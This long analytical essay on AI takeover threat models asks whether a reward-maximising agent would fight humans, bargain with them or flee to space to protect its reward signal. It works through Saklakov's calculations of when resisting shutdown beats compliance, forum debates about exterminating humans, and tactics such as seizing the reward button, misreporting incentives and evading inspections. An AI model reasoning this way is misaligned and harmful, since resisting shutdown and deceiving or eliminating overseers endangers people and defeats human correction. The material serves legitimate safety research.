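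This result holds for most rearrangements of the reward, and a particular agent may be an exception. Suppose a reward-seeker can end up shut down, in a small hideout or in any of three large empires. Its reward is 0 if it is shut down and 1 otherwise, so it has no preference between the hideout and an empire. If the 0 is moved to the hideout instead, the agent prefers an empire. If the 0 is moved to one of the empires, the hideout and the other two empires are equally good. Of the five possible arrangements, one favors empires, none favors the hideout, and four are ties, including the agent's original reward.

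Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that barely discount future reward will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also say they don't yet understand formally whether seeking power in their sense tends to disempower others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect the agent towards other outcomes. The extended theorem still compares many settings, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one known setting will do.

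### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about power: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which does not follow from the first. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it.

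Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, then acquiring a planet promotes the reward-seeker's goal even if it makes the reward signal only one part in a billion safer. This doesn't show that the agent would accept any danger to get the planet.

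*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a later paper by Thorstad, tests Turner and colleagues' reasoning by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then offering agents a Dreamland would remove the threat. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but the argument about shutdown also relies on counting states individually.

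An agent that withdraws into a rich virtual world may have as many states available to it as one that rules a planet. We can't predict whether an agent would choose the virtual world or the planet by counting states unless we know which differences between states matter to it.

Some of Thorstad's other objections carry less weight here. One reason people don't rob banks is that they care about other things, and designers could give an AI similar concerns or make it value the region where people live. A pure reward-seeker has no such concerns by definition, so these objections affect whether anyone will build one, not what it would do. Thorstad also suggests limiting the agent's utility or making it averse to risk, but the ten-paperclip agent shows that a limit on utility isn't enough by itself.

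Gallow's doubts about Bostrom's list come from studying an agent with randomly chosen desires. In any single decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of decisions, it tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. Suppose it sees 100 prizes one at a time, and taking one ends the game. It will usually decline the first, since there is only a 1% chance that this is the prize it wants most.

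A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow describes an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible decisions, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop, despite a one-in-six risk of death each time.

These results depend on treating the agent's desires about different worlds as independent. Real agents probably value similar worlds similarly. A reward-seeker is an extreme case because it values any two worlds equally if they give it the same rewards. It would refuse Russian roulette unless surviving made its reward signal considerably safer. Gallow's argument therefore weakens the claim that almost any agent would seek resources, but it can't show that a reward-seeker wouldn't.

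Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise describes Gallow's and Thorstad's work in general as mainly showing a lack of support for the claim that agents seek power. Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. In a model where agents choose paths through a tree of decisions and chance events, several kinds of power are useful for most possible goals. However, an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, because different options suit different goals. Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and Carlsmith also finds the case for expecting a takeover clearest for such agents.

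## Fighting, bargaining or leaving

A reward-seeker that has fixed its signal at the maximum still shares a planet with people who could switch it off. It could attack them, make a deal with them, or go where they can't reach it. Ring and Orseau mentioned all three options, but their model gives no reason to expect one over the others.

### The button on the spaceship

LessWrong users argued about this choice in 2013, in the comments on a post about why an AI that understands what people want may still not care. One commenter argued that an agent like AIXI, while it was weak, would ask its users for clarification and avoid surprising them, because displeased users give no reward. Once it could safely do so, it would wipe them out and take over the button that delivers its reward. Its earlier good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that it was safe.

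Whether AIXI itself would go this far was already disputed. Yudkowsky had written that Hutter came to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button. Hutter denied saying so and regarded these as mainly open questions.

In *All of Broolucks's Comments + Replies*, collected on LessWrong, the user Broolucks argued that the agent had no need to kill anyone. It would be simpler and less risky to build a spaceship and travel from star to star with the button on board, because nobody would seriously try to pursue it. Broolucks added that by then many weaker or specialised AIs might be guarding the world's resources, which could make a takeover too difficult and risky to be worth attempting.

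Another user, TheOtherDave, asked whether agents usually do better by abandoning a place they know to weaker rivals and setting off for an unknown one with a fraction of their resources, and found that implausible. Broolucks replied that the argument depends on what this particular agent wants. It needs only the button and enough of itself to keep pressing it, so it doesn't compete for anything else.

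The agent has no reason to attack people who don't threaten the button. If they do threaten it, the agent can seize the button and keep doing what they ask, since it would already have everything it wants and stopping would only provoke them. Broolucks thought that leaving would protect the agent even better. It could discard most of itself and drift with a large battery between galaxies, where neither people nor another superintelligence would ever disturb it, and it might outlast the stars. A paperclip maximiser couldn't do this, because it would leave behind the steel it needs to make paperclips.

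TheOtherDave accepted the point and added that the button is much harder to keep near other agents, since the agent would have to neutralise any that might take it. Another participant pointed out that the battery might give the agent the longest time but not the most reward. The plan therefore suits an agent that wants its signal to last, but not one that wants as many moments of reward as possible, which would need energy to run faster.

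### The people left behind

The user wedrifid took the opposite view, writing in a reply on Broolucks's page that superintelligent agents trained on human feedback would mostly fail in the same way, by conquering everything they could ever reach, killing whatever threatened them and supplying themselves with perfect feedback. Wedrifid apparently also wrote a reply to TheOtherDave, which said that the agent should obviously eliminate anyone with even a 0.00001% chance of taking the button away.

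TheOtherDave objected that this ignores the risk of losing the button in a failed attack. The agent should attack only if the expected harm of losing the button after hiding is greater than the expected harm of losing it in a fight.

Neither side disputed this test, but wedrifid thought the answer was clear. People are slow and stupid compared with a superintelligence, so the agent would run essentially no risk in destroying them. Ignoring them would be far more dangerous, because the agent's own existence proves that people can build a superintelligence, and they might recklessly build another that doesn't limit itself to pressing a button.

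Broolucks was relying on distance to keep the ship safe from other superintelligences as well as from people. That works best against a rival that would have to search for the ship. A rival that wanted matter could take the ship apart along with everything else in the region, even if it wasn't looking for it. Instead of killing everyone to prevent this, the agent might destroy the factories that make advanced computer chips and then leave. That would delay a rival with less effort than a war of extermination, though people could rebuild them.

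The two also disagreed about resources. TheOtherDave thought the agent could estimate what it needed to keep pressing the button for the expected lifetime of the universe. If exterminating all known life would take more than that, an attack would waste resources the agent might need later. The other replied that conquest would bring in more resources than it used up, and that more would always be useful because, for practical purposes, the universe ends when they run out.

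The agent might be unsure about the physics of the distant future. Someone, possibly wedrifid, replied that this uncertainty also favoured expansion. If any theory the agent considered made survival depend on having as many resources as possible, the agent should gather power now and research the physics with whatever resources it could spare.

This is a strong argument for an agent that doesn't discount the future. Suppose the agent expects to last a billion years on a small stock of matter, but sees a 1% chance that a galaxy's worth would let it last a thousand times longer. With the galaxy, its expected duration is about 11 billion years, so it should accept up to a 91% risk of ruin to get it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step puts almost no value on years that far away.

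The agent might also leave first and expand later in a region where nobody lives. This would avoid an early fight with people, but large mines and power stations are easier to find than a drifting battery. If the agent's safety depends on staying hidden, each new project makes it safer only if it reduces other dangers by more than it increases the risk of discovery.

In another forum discussion about AIXI, a commenter compared leaving with killing everyone. Leaving takes fewer resources. Killing everyone would make the button safer if it succeeded, but the plan is more complicated and so more likely to fail. The commenter thought a rational agent aware of its own mortality should leave. The commenter expected AIXI itself to do neither, since it doesn't understand that pulling out its power cord would end its rewards. It would press its button until the electricity ran out, although it might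 do considerable damage on the way to that state.

### What a fight is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, turns the choice between staying and fighting into a calculation. An agent receives a reward *r* at each step while it runs. As long as it remains under human control, there is a chance *p* per step that people permanently shut it down, after which it receives nothing. It can instead "confront" them, which costs it *C* once and ends the danger for good. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth

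$$V_{\text{comply}}=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)},\qquad V_{\text{fight}}=-C+\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

Compliance is worth the same as a signal with hazard rate *p*. Fighting gives the agent a secure stream of rewards, but the stream begins one step late because the agent earns nothing on the step when it fights. The agent should fight if *V*fight is the larger of the two. With *r* set to 1, that means when the cost is below

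$$C^*=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, this limit is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps of reward to remove the danger. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, the limit is 3.74. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown per step wouldn't fight even if fighting took nothing beyond the one reward it would miss, because that reward is worth more to it than the added safety.

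Saklakov also works out how patient the agent must be before a cost-free fight becomes worthwhile. The threshold is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{1-\sqrt p}{1-p}$$

which is about 0.91 when *p* is 1%. Any positive cost raises it.

The agent fights either immediately or never. It gains nothing by waiting, because in the model every takeover succeeds and forfeits the same amount of reward whenever it happens. If the agent would instead lose everything by failing, then in the main example it needs a success rate of about 51% to beat compliance, even when the attempt itself forfeits no reward. If the attempt forfeits 10 steps of reward, it needs about 61%. An agent that expects to become stronger may also do better to wait until it can win while giving up less reward.

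Saklakov describes a game in which people either trust the agent or move first to shut it down, while the agent either cooperates or fights. If the agent would gain by fighting people who trust it, those who understand this won't trust it, so peace isn't stable. If it would lose by fighting them, mutual trust can be stable but isn't guaranteed, because the game then resembles a security dilemma, in which each side may attack simply because it expects the other to.

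The model keeps *p* fixed, so it leaves out part of this spiral. If suspicion raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10% per step, the value of complying falls from about 50 to about 9, and the agent should now accept a loss of up to about 90 to fight. When people become more willing to shut the agent down, it has more reason to attack, and reassurance would give it less.

Saklakov draws on Turner and colleagues' theorem to argue that almost any agent without a built-in aversion to harming people has an incentive to seize control. That claim is stronger than the model's arithmetic supports. When the loss from fighting rises from 1 to 50 in the main example, the agent goes from strongly preferring a takeover to slightly preferring compliance, even though its goal stays the same. The argument also assumes that the agent can escape the risk of shutdown only by overpowering people, which would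 be false if it could leave on a spaceship.

Saklakov proves that an agent that assigns an enormous penalty to harming people would never fight, but the result follows directly from making *C* large enough. Like a penalty for using resources, this penalty would have to be part of the agent's final goal.

### Adding a way out

Suppose the agent can also leave by ship. Its reward is 1 per step, its discount factor is 0.99, and it has a 1% chance of shutdown at each step if it stays. If it leaves, it gives up *L* steps' worth of reward and its chance of shutdown falls to 0.1% per step. For simplicity, assume the agent still collects its reward while fighting or leaving, so fighting is worth 100 − *C* rather than 99 − *C*.

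| Option | Chance per step of losing the reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1% | About 50 |
| Leave | 0.1% | About 91 − *L* |
| Fight | None | 100 − *C* |

Leaving beats fighting if *L* is more than 9 below *C*. It beats compliance if *L* is less than about 41. Which option wins depends on both costs:

| Cost of fighting | Cost of leaving | Comply | Leave | Fight | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
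| 5 | 2 | 50 | 89 | 95 | Fight |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 86 | 80 | Leave |
| 60 | 45 | 50 | 46 | 40 | Comply |

Since *L* can't be negative, leaving can be better than fighting only if the agent would lose more than 9 steps of reward in a fight. This puts a number on wedrifid's argument that an agent that can beat people with almost no loss or risk should do so, however little reward it would give up for the ship.

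But the advantage of 9 depends on victory removing all danger, and the winner of a war would still face component failures and asteroids. If these hazards account for all of the 0.1% risk that the ship also faces, fighting is worth 91 − *C*, and the agent should choose whichever option gives up less reward. A chance of defeat has a similar effect. With a 9% chance of immediate ruin, a fight otherwise worth 100 is worth 91 before subtracting *C*.

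The value of leaving depends partly on how likely a rival superintelligence is to find and destroy the ship. If people have a 1% chance per step of building a rival, and a tenth of such rivals would find and destroy the ship, the agent faces a danger of about 0.1% per step, as in the table. If every rival would do so, the danger would be 1% per step, and the agent would be no safer than it was at home. If only one rival in a thousand would, leaving would be worth almost 100 before subtracting anything for the voyage. Broolucks and wedrifid could agree about how likely people are to build a rival and still disagree about the value of leaving, because it is uncertain whether hiding would work against a superintelligence.

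Patience makes a large difference too. The next table keeps the same dangers and gives each option's value before costs.

| Discount factor | Comply | Leave | Fight | Extra cost worth paying to fight instead of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 909 | 10,000 | 9,091 |

An impatient agent cares so little about the remaining danger that it will choose whichever way out uses up less reward, if it acts at all. A very patient agent would give up thousands of steps of reward to remove a danger of 0.1% per step, but it would give up nearly as much to hide better. If the agent in the last row could find a place where the danger was only one in a million per step, leaving would be worth about 9,901 steps of reward, and it would give up only 99 more to fight instead. The case for a patient agent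 withdrawing therefore requires a hiding place that is extremely safe, or at least about as safe as a conquered Earth.

### An industrial base beyond Earth

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, adds another option to Saklakov's choice. The agent cooperates with people while it uses Earth's industry to build its own in space, gradually becoming less dependent on them. Potapov argues that discussions of AI takeover often treat control of Earth as the main route to resources and safety, although machines don't need a habitable planet and there is far more energy and matter elsewhere.

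The move would happen in stages. At first, the off-Earth base would get bulk materials locally and import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts, but over time it would make more of its own equipment. Potapov uses Mars as an example because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, rock from which machines could extract metals, and probably nuclear fuels. With much better robotics and planning, the move might take several decades to a century.

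This changes the quantities in Saklakov's model over time. The chance of shutdown *p* falls as the agent moves its computers and power supplies away from Earth. The cost *C* of fighting is high at first, because a war would cut the agent off from factories it still needs. Cooperation may also raise the agent's reward *r* by giving it access to better equipment. Potapov concludes that peace should be stable under a wider range of conditions than in the original model, but argues this qualitatively and doesn't calculate the range.

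The last of the three effects does little to encourage cooperation from an agent whose reward signal is already at its maximum, so the case for cooperation depends on the risk of shutdown and the losses from a war.

Potapov thinks patience can make cooperation more attractive, since an early war might destroy a long and valuable future. In Saklakov's model, however, patience makes the agent more willing to fight. These views are compatible if an early war is likely to fail and the base will eventually be very safe. Otherwise, fighting is the better choice according to the patience table.

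The plan's value also depends on how long the base takes to build. If construction takes 10 steps with a 1% chance of shutdown at each, and the danger then falls to 0.1% per step, the plan is worth about 84 before subtracting any value lost to construction. If construction takes 50 steps, the plan is worth about 65, because people may well switch the agent off before it finishes. An agent that could win a war at a loss of 20 would choose the 10-step project if it lost little value by building the base, but it would fight rather than spend 50 steps on construction. If people trusted the agent enough to keep the chance of shutdown at 0.1% per step during construction, the plan would be worth about 91 however long it took.

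People might not become more trusting, though. A project that will put the agent beyond their reach also gives them a deadline for stopping it. Potapov recognises that people may be unable to commit to keep cooperating if they come to see the agent as more threatening, and that the agent may be unable to show that it won't seize control if it gets the chance. The hope is that knowing about the peaceful route will lead both sides to expect cooperation, and so make it more likely.

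Work in space also makes it easier for the agent to seize its reward channel. Long robotic missions need more independence and looser supervision, and Potapov notes that people may naturally lose control as a result. Such work could reduce the agent's reason to attack people while making it harder for them to correct its goals.

In the forum argument, Broolucks imagined an agent that discards most of itself and drifts off with a battery, whereas Potapov's agent leaves in order to grow. A reward-seeker with small needs could use the early stages of such a base to make a few spare parts and then stop, but an agent that wanted unlimited resources would initially have the same reasons to cooperate.

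### Once the agent is independent

An agent that cooperates while it needs Earth may attack once it doesn't. Suppose the agent would lose 60 in a war while it depends on human factories. Fighting is then worth 40 and compliance 50, so it cooperates. By the time its base can supply itself, the danger has fallen to 0.1% per step and staying at peace is worth 91. But the agent might now lose only 5 in a war, because it has nothing left at stake on Earth. Fighting would then be worth 95, so it would attack.

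The agent may have no reason to attack if people account for only a small part of the remaining danger. Suppose they cause a tenth of it, and failing machinery and natural hazards cause the rest. Eliminating everyone would then raise the value of the agent's future from about 91.0 to about 91.8. That gain wouldn't justify a war that reduced that value by 5, or even by 1, but it would justify one that reduced it by almost nothing.

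Potapov takes the more hopeful of these views. Independence could remove many of the reasons for conflict, because the agent would no longer compete for Earth's resources or have to fear the people who control its power supply. How it then treated people would depend on its goals, and Potapov doesn't claim that distance would make it kind.

A reward-seeker's remaining reason to fight people would be that they might attack it or build something that does. If it doesn't expect that, it can ignore them. But its goal also gives it no reason to help them once they have nothing to offer that makes its reward signal safer. An agent that had promised to send energy or knowledge back to Earth might stop as soon as people could no longer punish it for stopping.

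### What people could offer

If an agent's reward signal is capped, people could strike a deal with it. They would leave its register at 1, keep its computer running and promise never to switch it off. This might cost them no more than the electricity and maintenance, far less than a war would.

People can't make up for an unreliable promise by offering the reward-seeker more. A paperclip maximiser that doubted a promise of one factory might accept a one-in-two chance of three. The reward-seeker can't use a signal of 3, so people have to offer it reliability instead.

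In the earlier example, the agent could fight by giving up 20 units of reward, and fighting was worth 80 to it. To match this, a promise would have to reduce the chance of shutdown from 1% to about 0.25% per step. If the agent could leave by giving up only 5 units, leaving would be worth 86, and the promise would have to reduce the chance to about 0.16% per step. An offer that looks generous to people could easily fail to meet either standard.

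One government's promise wouldn't be enough if others could still attack. Even if everyone who signed an agreement kept it, a 1% chance per step that somebody else would destroy the agent would leave its future worth only 50. People would also have to promise not to build a rival superintelligence, and some group would have to enforce that promise against everyone capable of breaking it.

*Reward button alignment* describes a bargain with an agent that doesn't yet control its reward. The programmers connect its reward function to a physical button on a wall. The agent will generally come to want people to press the button, much as an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. The programmers can then offer to press it in return for work. They can exchange each press for a small piece of work, so neither side has to trust a promise about the distant future.

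People can judge whether a bridge stands up more easily than whether a long theoretical argument is right. One participant in a forum discussion objected that an agent working for approval would care about producing research that convinces people, not about solving the problem. The objection applies especially to AI safety research, where experts have disagreed for years and a wrong argument may be persuasive. Another participant thought people planning to control AIs had paid too little attention to stopping an AI from seizing the button.

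The temptation to seize the button grows as people press it less often. If they press it on 60% of steps and there is a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the agent's future under the arrangement is worth only about 30. Seizing the button would make it worth 100 − *C*, so the agent should seize it if *C* is below about 70. If people pressed the button on every step, that threshold would fall to about 50, but the agent would then be rewarded whether or not it did the work, which would defeat the purpose of the button.

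People could instead offer to help the agent leave. If the agent gives up 20 steps of reward by fighting and 15 by leaving, it prefers to fight, by 80 to 76. If people supply a rocket and equipment that save it 10 steps of reward, leaving becomes worth 86, so the agent prefers to leave. Providing this help might be much cheaper for people than defending themselves. However, the agent might intend to build an empire and return, and people might not be able to tell before launch.

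Saklakov suggests that verifying an agent's incentives may be at least as hard as finding the best plan for an agent that can see only part of its world. That planning problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists generally expect such problems to take impractically long to solve in the worst cases. Checking a particular agent might still be possible, since worst cases can be far harder than typical ones. If people knew an agent's goal, its patience and the costs it faced, they could work out its choice from the formulas above, but the agent would have a reason to misreport those facts.

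The agent might pretend to need very little so that people would help it leave, or exaggerate its ability to fight so that they would make concessions. People have similar reasons to overstate how reliable their promises are and how well they could defend themselves.

A bargain could rely less on trust if breaking it brought an immediate loss. Potapov suggests giving the agent essential supplies only if it keeps within limits set for each stage. People might, for example, deliver replacement processors only after inspecting the base. The agent would have a reason to allow inspections as long as it couldn't make the processors itself. As it got closer to making them, it would have less to lose by refusing, and people who expected it to refuse would have a reason to stop deliveries early. If the agent foresaw this, it might store spare processors from the beginning, which would look to the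 inspectors like preparation for a fight.

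## What space offers an agent that guards one reward signal

An agent that has left Earth, or won control of it, still has to decide how much of space to take. Its reward signal needs power, working parts and protection. Power is the easiest to estimate. A machine that draws one watt for ten billion years uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, the energy released by fusing roughly 500 kg of hydrogen into helium.

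| Running time in years | Hydrogen needed for one watt | Comparable mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 500 kg | A concert piano |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹² kg | An asteroid 1.7 km across |
| 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²² kg | Two thirds of the Moon |
| 10³⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ kg | A quarter of Jupiter |

The table stops at 10³⁴ years because ordinary matter may decay after that. An agent needs few resources to survive for a long time but many to survive indefinitely.

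The agent could save its fuel by living on starlight, since the smallest stars shine for trillions of years. Sunlight supplies about 0.005 watts per square metre at 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, according to *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), a paper on how astronomers might find cold computers around other stars. A 200-square-metre collector would gather one watt there. An agent with a capped signal therefore does not need a second planet for power, unless it plans for something like 10³⁰ years.

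### The energy cost of computing

One watt may be far more than the agent needs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory cell whatever it held before, must release a minimum amount of heat:

$$E=k_BT\ln 2$$

Here *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 degrees above absolute zero (10 K), so a joule can erase thirty times as many bits at 10 K. A perfectly efficient machine that erased 10¹⁵ bits a second at that temperature would draw about a ten-millionth of a watt. The same 500 kg of hydrogen would run it for 10¹⁷ years. Today's computers use far more energy per erasure than this minimum.

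Storing a 1 in a register erases nothing, and a machine can avoid most erasures in its calculations by keeping intermediate results and then running the steps backwards. But heat and radiation flip bits, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that correcting those errors is irreversible. The energy needed for each correction never falls to zero, because the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves a background temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A finite stock of energy therefore allows only a finite number of corrections and cannot preserve the signal forever.

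### Repair and spare copies

The machine will wear out long before its fuel runs out. An agent can keep spare copies of itself in different places and replace any that fail. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that if the copies face independent dangers, their number needs to grow only logarithmically with time for the agent to have a chance of surviving forever.

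Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed per century, and the survivors replace any lost copies at the end of each century. An agent that starts with three copies, adds a fourth after 5,000 years and adds another each time its age grows fiftyfold would have 19 after 10³⁰ years. Its chance of ever losing them all would be about 1 in 10,000.

Over time, the agent has to build many more copies than it keeps at once. If each copy weighs 500 kg and its wreckage drifts away, replacements use about 3.5 million tonnes of matter over ten billion years, the mass of an asteroid some 150 metres across. Over 10³⁰ years, they use half the mass of the Sun. Unless the agent recycles the wreckage, replacements will use far more matter than fuel does.

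Copies give less protection when they share dangers. If nine in ten always survive or fail together, perhaps because they orbit the same unstable star, the agent needs 180 copies to be as safe as it would be with 19 independent ones. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared dangers to dominate in practice, including faults in the system that makes the replacements. Once shared dangers dominate, more copies add nothing, and the same diminishing return limited the fortress argument. The need for copies therefore gives the agent a reason to spread over several stars, but only a weak reason to fill a galaxy.

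### The cost of spreading

Filling one galaxy, or a great many, might take surprisingly few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers, which put more solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, and those send back power for more mining. Even if each batch of material takes five years to process and only a tenth of the power goes into lifting it, growth is exponential and the project uses up Mercury in 31 years.

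The collectors then power the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a machine that can build copies of itself from an asteroid. The machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight partly by analogy with acorns, which weigh as little as a gram and grow into oak trees. Most of a probe's mass is the rocket that slows it on arrival.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed as a share of light's | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed | Same, with a 500-tonne payload |
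|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies, and round this up to 40. The number of probes needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion.

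If the estimate is roughly right, the energy required is not a good reason for an agent with this technology to reject expansion. The agent still has to consider danger and delay. Anyone living in the solar system would notice Mercury disappear, so the agent would need to have dealt with its opponents already. A galaxy millions of light years away also couldn't make the signal safer until millions of years had passed.

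Leaving takes much less energy. A one-tonne ship moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, about what fusing 7 kg of hydrogen releases. Stopping takes at least as much again. At that speed the same grain of dust delivers only about 7 joules, so the ship needs far less shielding. It would cover 100 light years in 10,000 years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

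An agent might store its energy and use it later, because under Landauer's limit the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible should gather resources and then sleep until the universe has cooled. They called this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers, and offered it as a possible reason why astronomers see no aliens. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K. It will fall below the final background temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when a joule will be enough for some 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today.

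A more practical time to wake is in about 270 billion years, at a temperature of 10⁻⁸ K. Below that temperature, most errors come from particles tunnelling through barriers, and cooling the machine further doesn't reduce them.

A reward-seeker has a reason to sleep only if it counts rewards by its own steps, because the next reward then follows immediately, however long the pause. An agent that counts by calendar time gets no reward while it is off. An agent that counts by steps still has to survive the wait. Sleeping until its surroundings cool to 10⁻⁸ K multiplies the computing it can do by about 270 million. Assuming it could use its energy safely at either time, sleeping therefore increases its expected computing only if the hazard rate is below about 1 in 14 billion per year.

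*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that waiting does not help at all under present conditions. The temperature of the sky matters only to a machine that dumps its waste heat there. A machine with a hot block and a cold block can instead run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits, and put the waste heat into the cold block. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two blocks are from a common temperature, and that number is the same today as in a trillion years. The universe is full of matter in such uneven states.

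On their account, waiting becomes worthwhile only after a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling sky is another reason to seize matter, even matter that cannot supply energy. Inert material is enough to build an insulated box of background radiation, which can absorb waste heat without losing it to the sky.

Sandberg and colleagues had allowed that stores of order other than energy could be used to erase information, but assumed that such stores would usually take work to make. The reply is convincing for a universe that still has stars, so an agent that wants as many moments of reward as possible should expand and start computing straight away. An agent that wants a single capped signal can ignore the dispute for a very long time because it needs so little computing.

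### Expanding neighbours

An agent that needs only a small stock of matter still has to protect it from aliens as well as from people. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they hold and stop only when they meet each other. If life has to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level, most advanced life should appear much later than we have. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for newcomers, so advanced life has to appear before then.

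"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that civilisations that expand and visibly change the space they occupy already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They must be spreading at more than half the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones in our sky.

The estimate depends on those unlikely "hard steps", and on treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and offers a simpler model without them. In that model, machines spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would have taken half the universe by now if they arose more than about once per million galaxies. We evidently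 live in a region they haven't reached, but we can't tell from the calculation whether they are extremely rare or we are lucky.

If the agent expects to meet a stranger in about a billion years, strangers add at most about one in a billion to its yearly chance of being destroyed. It can ignore this risk if other dangers will probably destroy it within a million years, but not if it has made itself safe enough to last for billions. In that case, it has three main defences against strangers.

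The agent can stay too small to be worth finding, since half a tonne of hydrogen is worthless to a civilisation that mines stars. The safest places hold little else to mine, but they are also far from any star that could supply power.

The agent can also move out of reach. The expansion of space will eventually separate clusters of galaxies so completely that nothing can cross between them. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this will happen in roughly 100 billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a faster escape, in which a group heads for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that no pursuer can catch it once anyone learns its direction.

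Alternatively, the agent can expand before others do. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might still send "police probes" to all of them, because launching the probes takes so few resources and somebody else might otherwise use those galaxies against it. For a very patient reward-seeker, this is a better reason to expand than gaining energy. If the agent stays at home, it may one day have to bargain with a neighbour that controls millions of galaxies. But it doesn't need to hurry. If the meeting is a billion years away, spending a million years testing its probes would shrink the volume it eventually holds by only about 0.3%.

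Police probes also endanger an agent that hides. Sandberg and colleagues say that civilisations with limited goals might be content to stay at home and wait, but they call this risky when expanding civilisations may be around.

### Whether a hidden agent would be visible

Everything that computes gives off heat. Running colder only spreads the same heat over a larger surface, so an agent hides its heat by using less power. By Garrett's figures, radiating one watt takes a two-sided panel of 11 square metres at 30 K and 425 square metres, about the size of a basketball court, at 12 K.

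A machine that gives off one watt of waste heat would be hard to detect. Garrett calculates that existing surveys of nearby stars could in principle reveal cold waste heat of about 10²⁰ watts, and that a trillion-watt machine 65 light years away would be undetectable. An instrument that could just detect 10²⁰ watts from that distance would have to be within about 60,000 km to detect one watt at the same temperature. A future civilisation will have better instruments, but also an enormous volume to search.

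Large civilizations can also escape our telescopes. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) reports that earlier limits on the waste heat of galaxies applied only to structures that intercept at least 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight. For single stars, *Project Hephaistos* (2026) calls its first limits relatively weak except for nearly complete shells, because warm dust around young stars looks similar. The lack of detections so far is therefore poor evidence that nobody has expanded.

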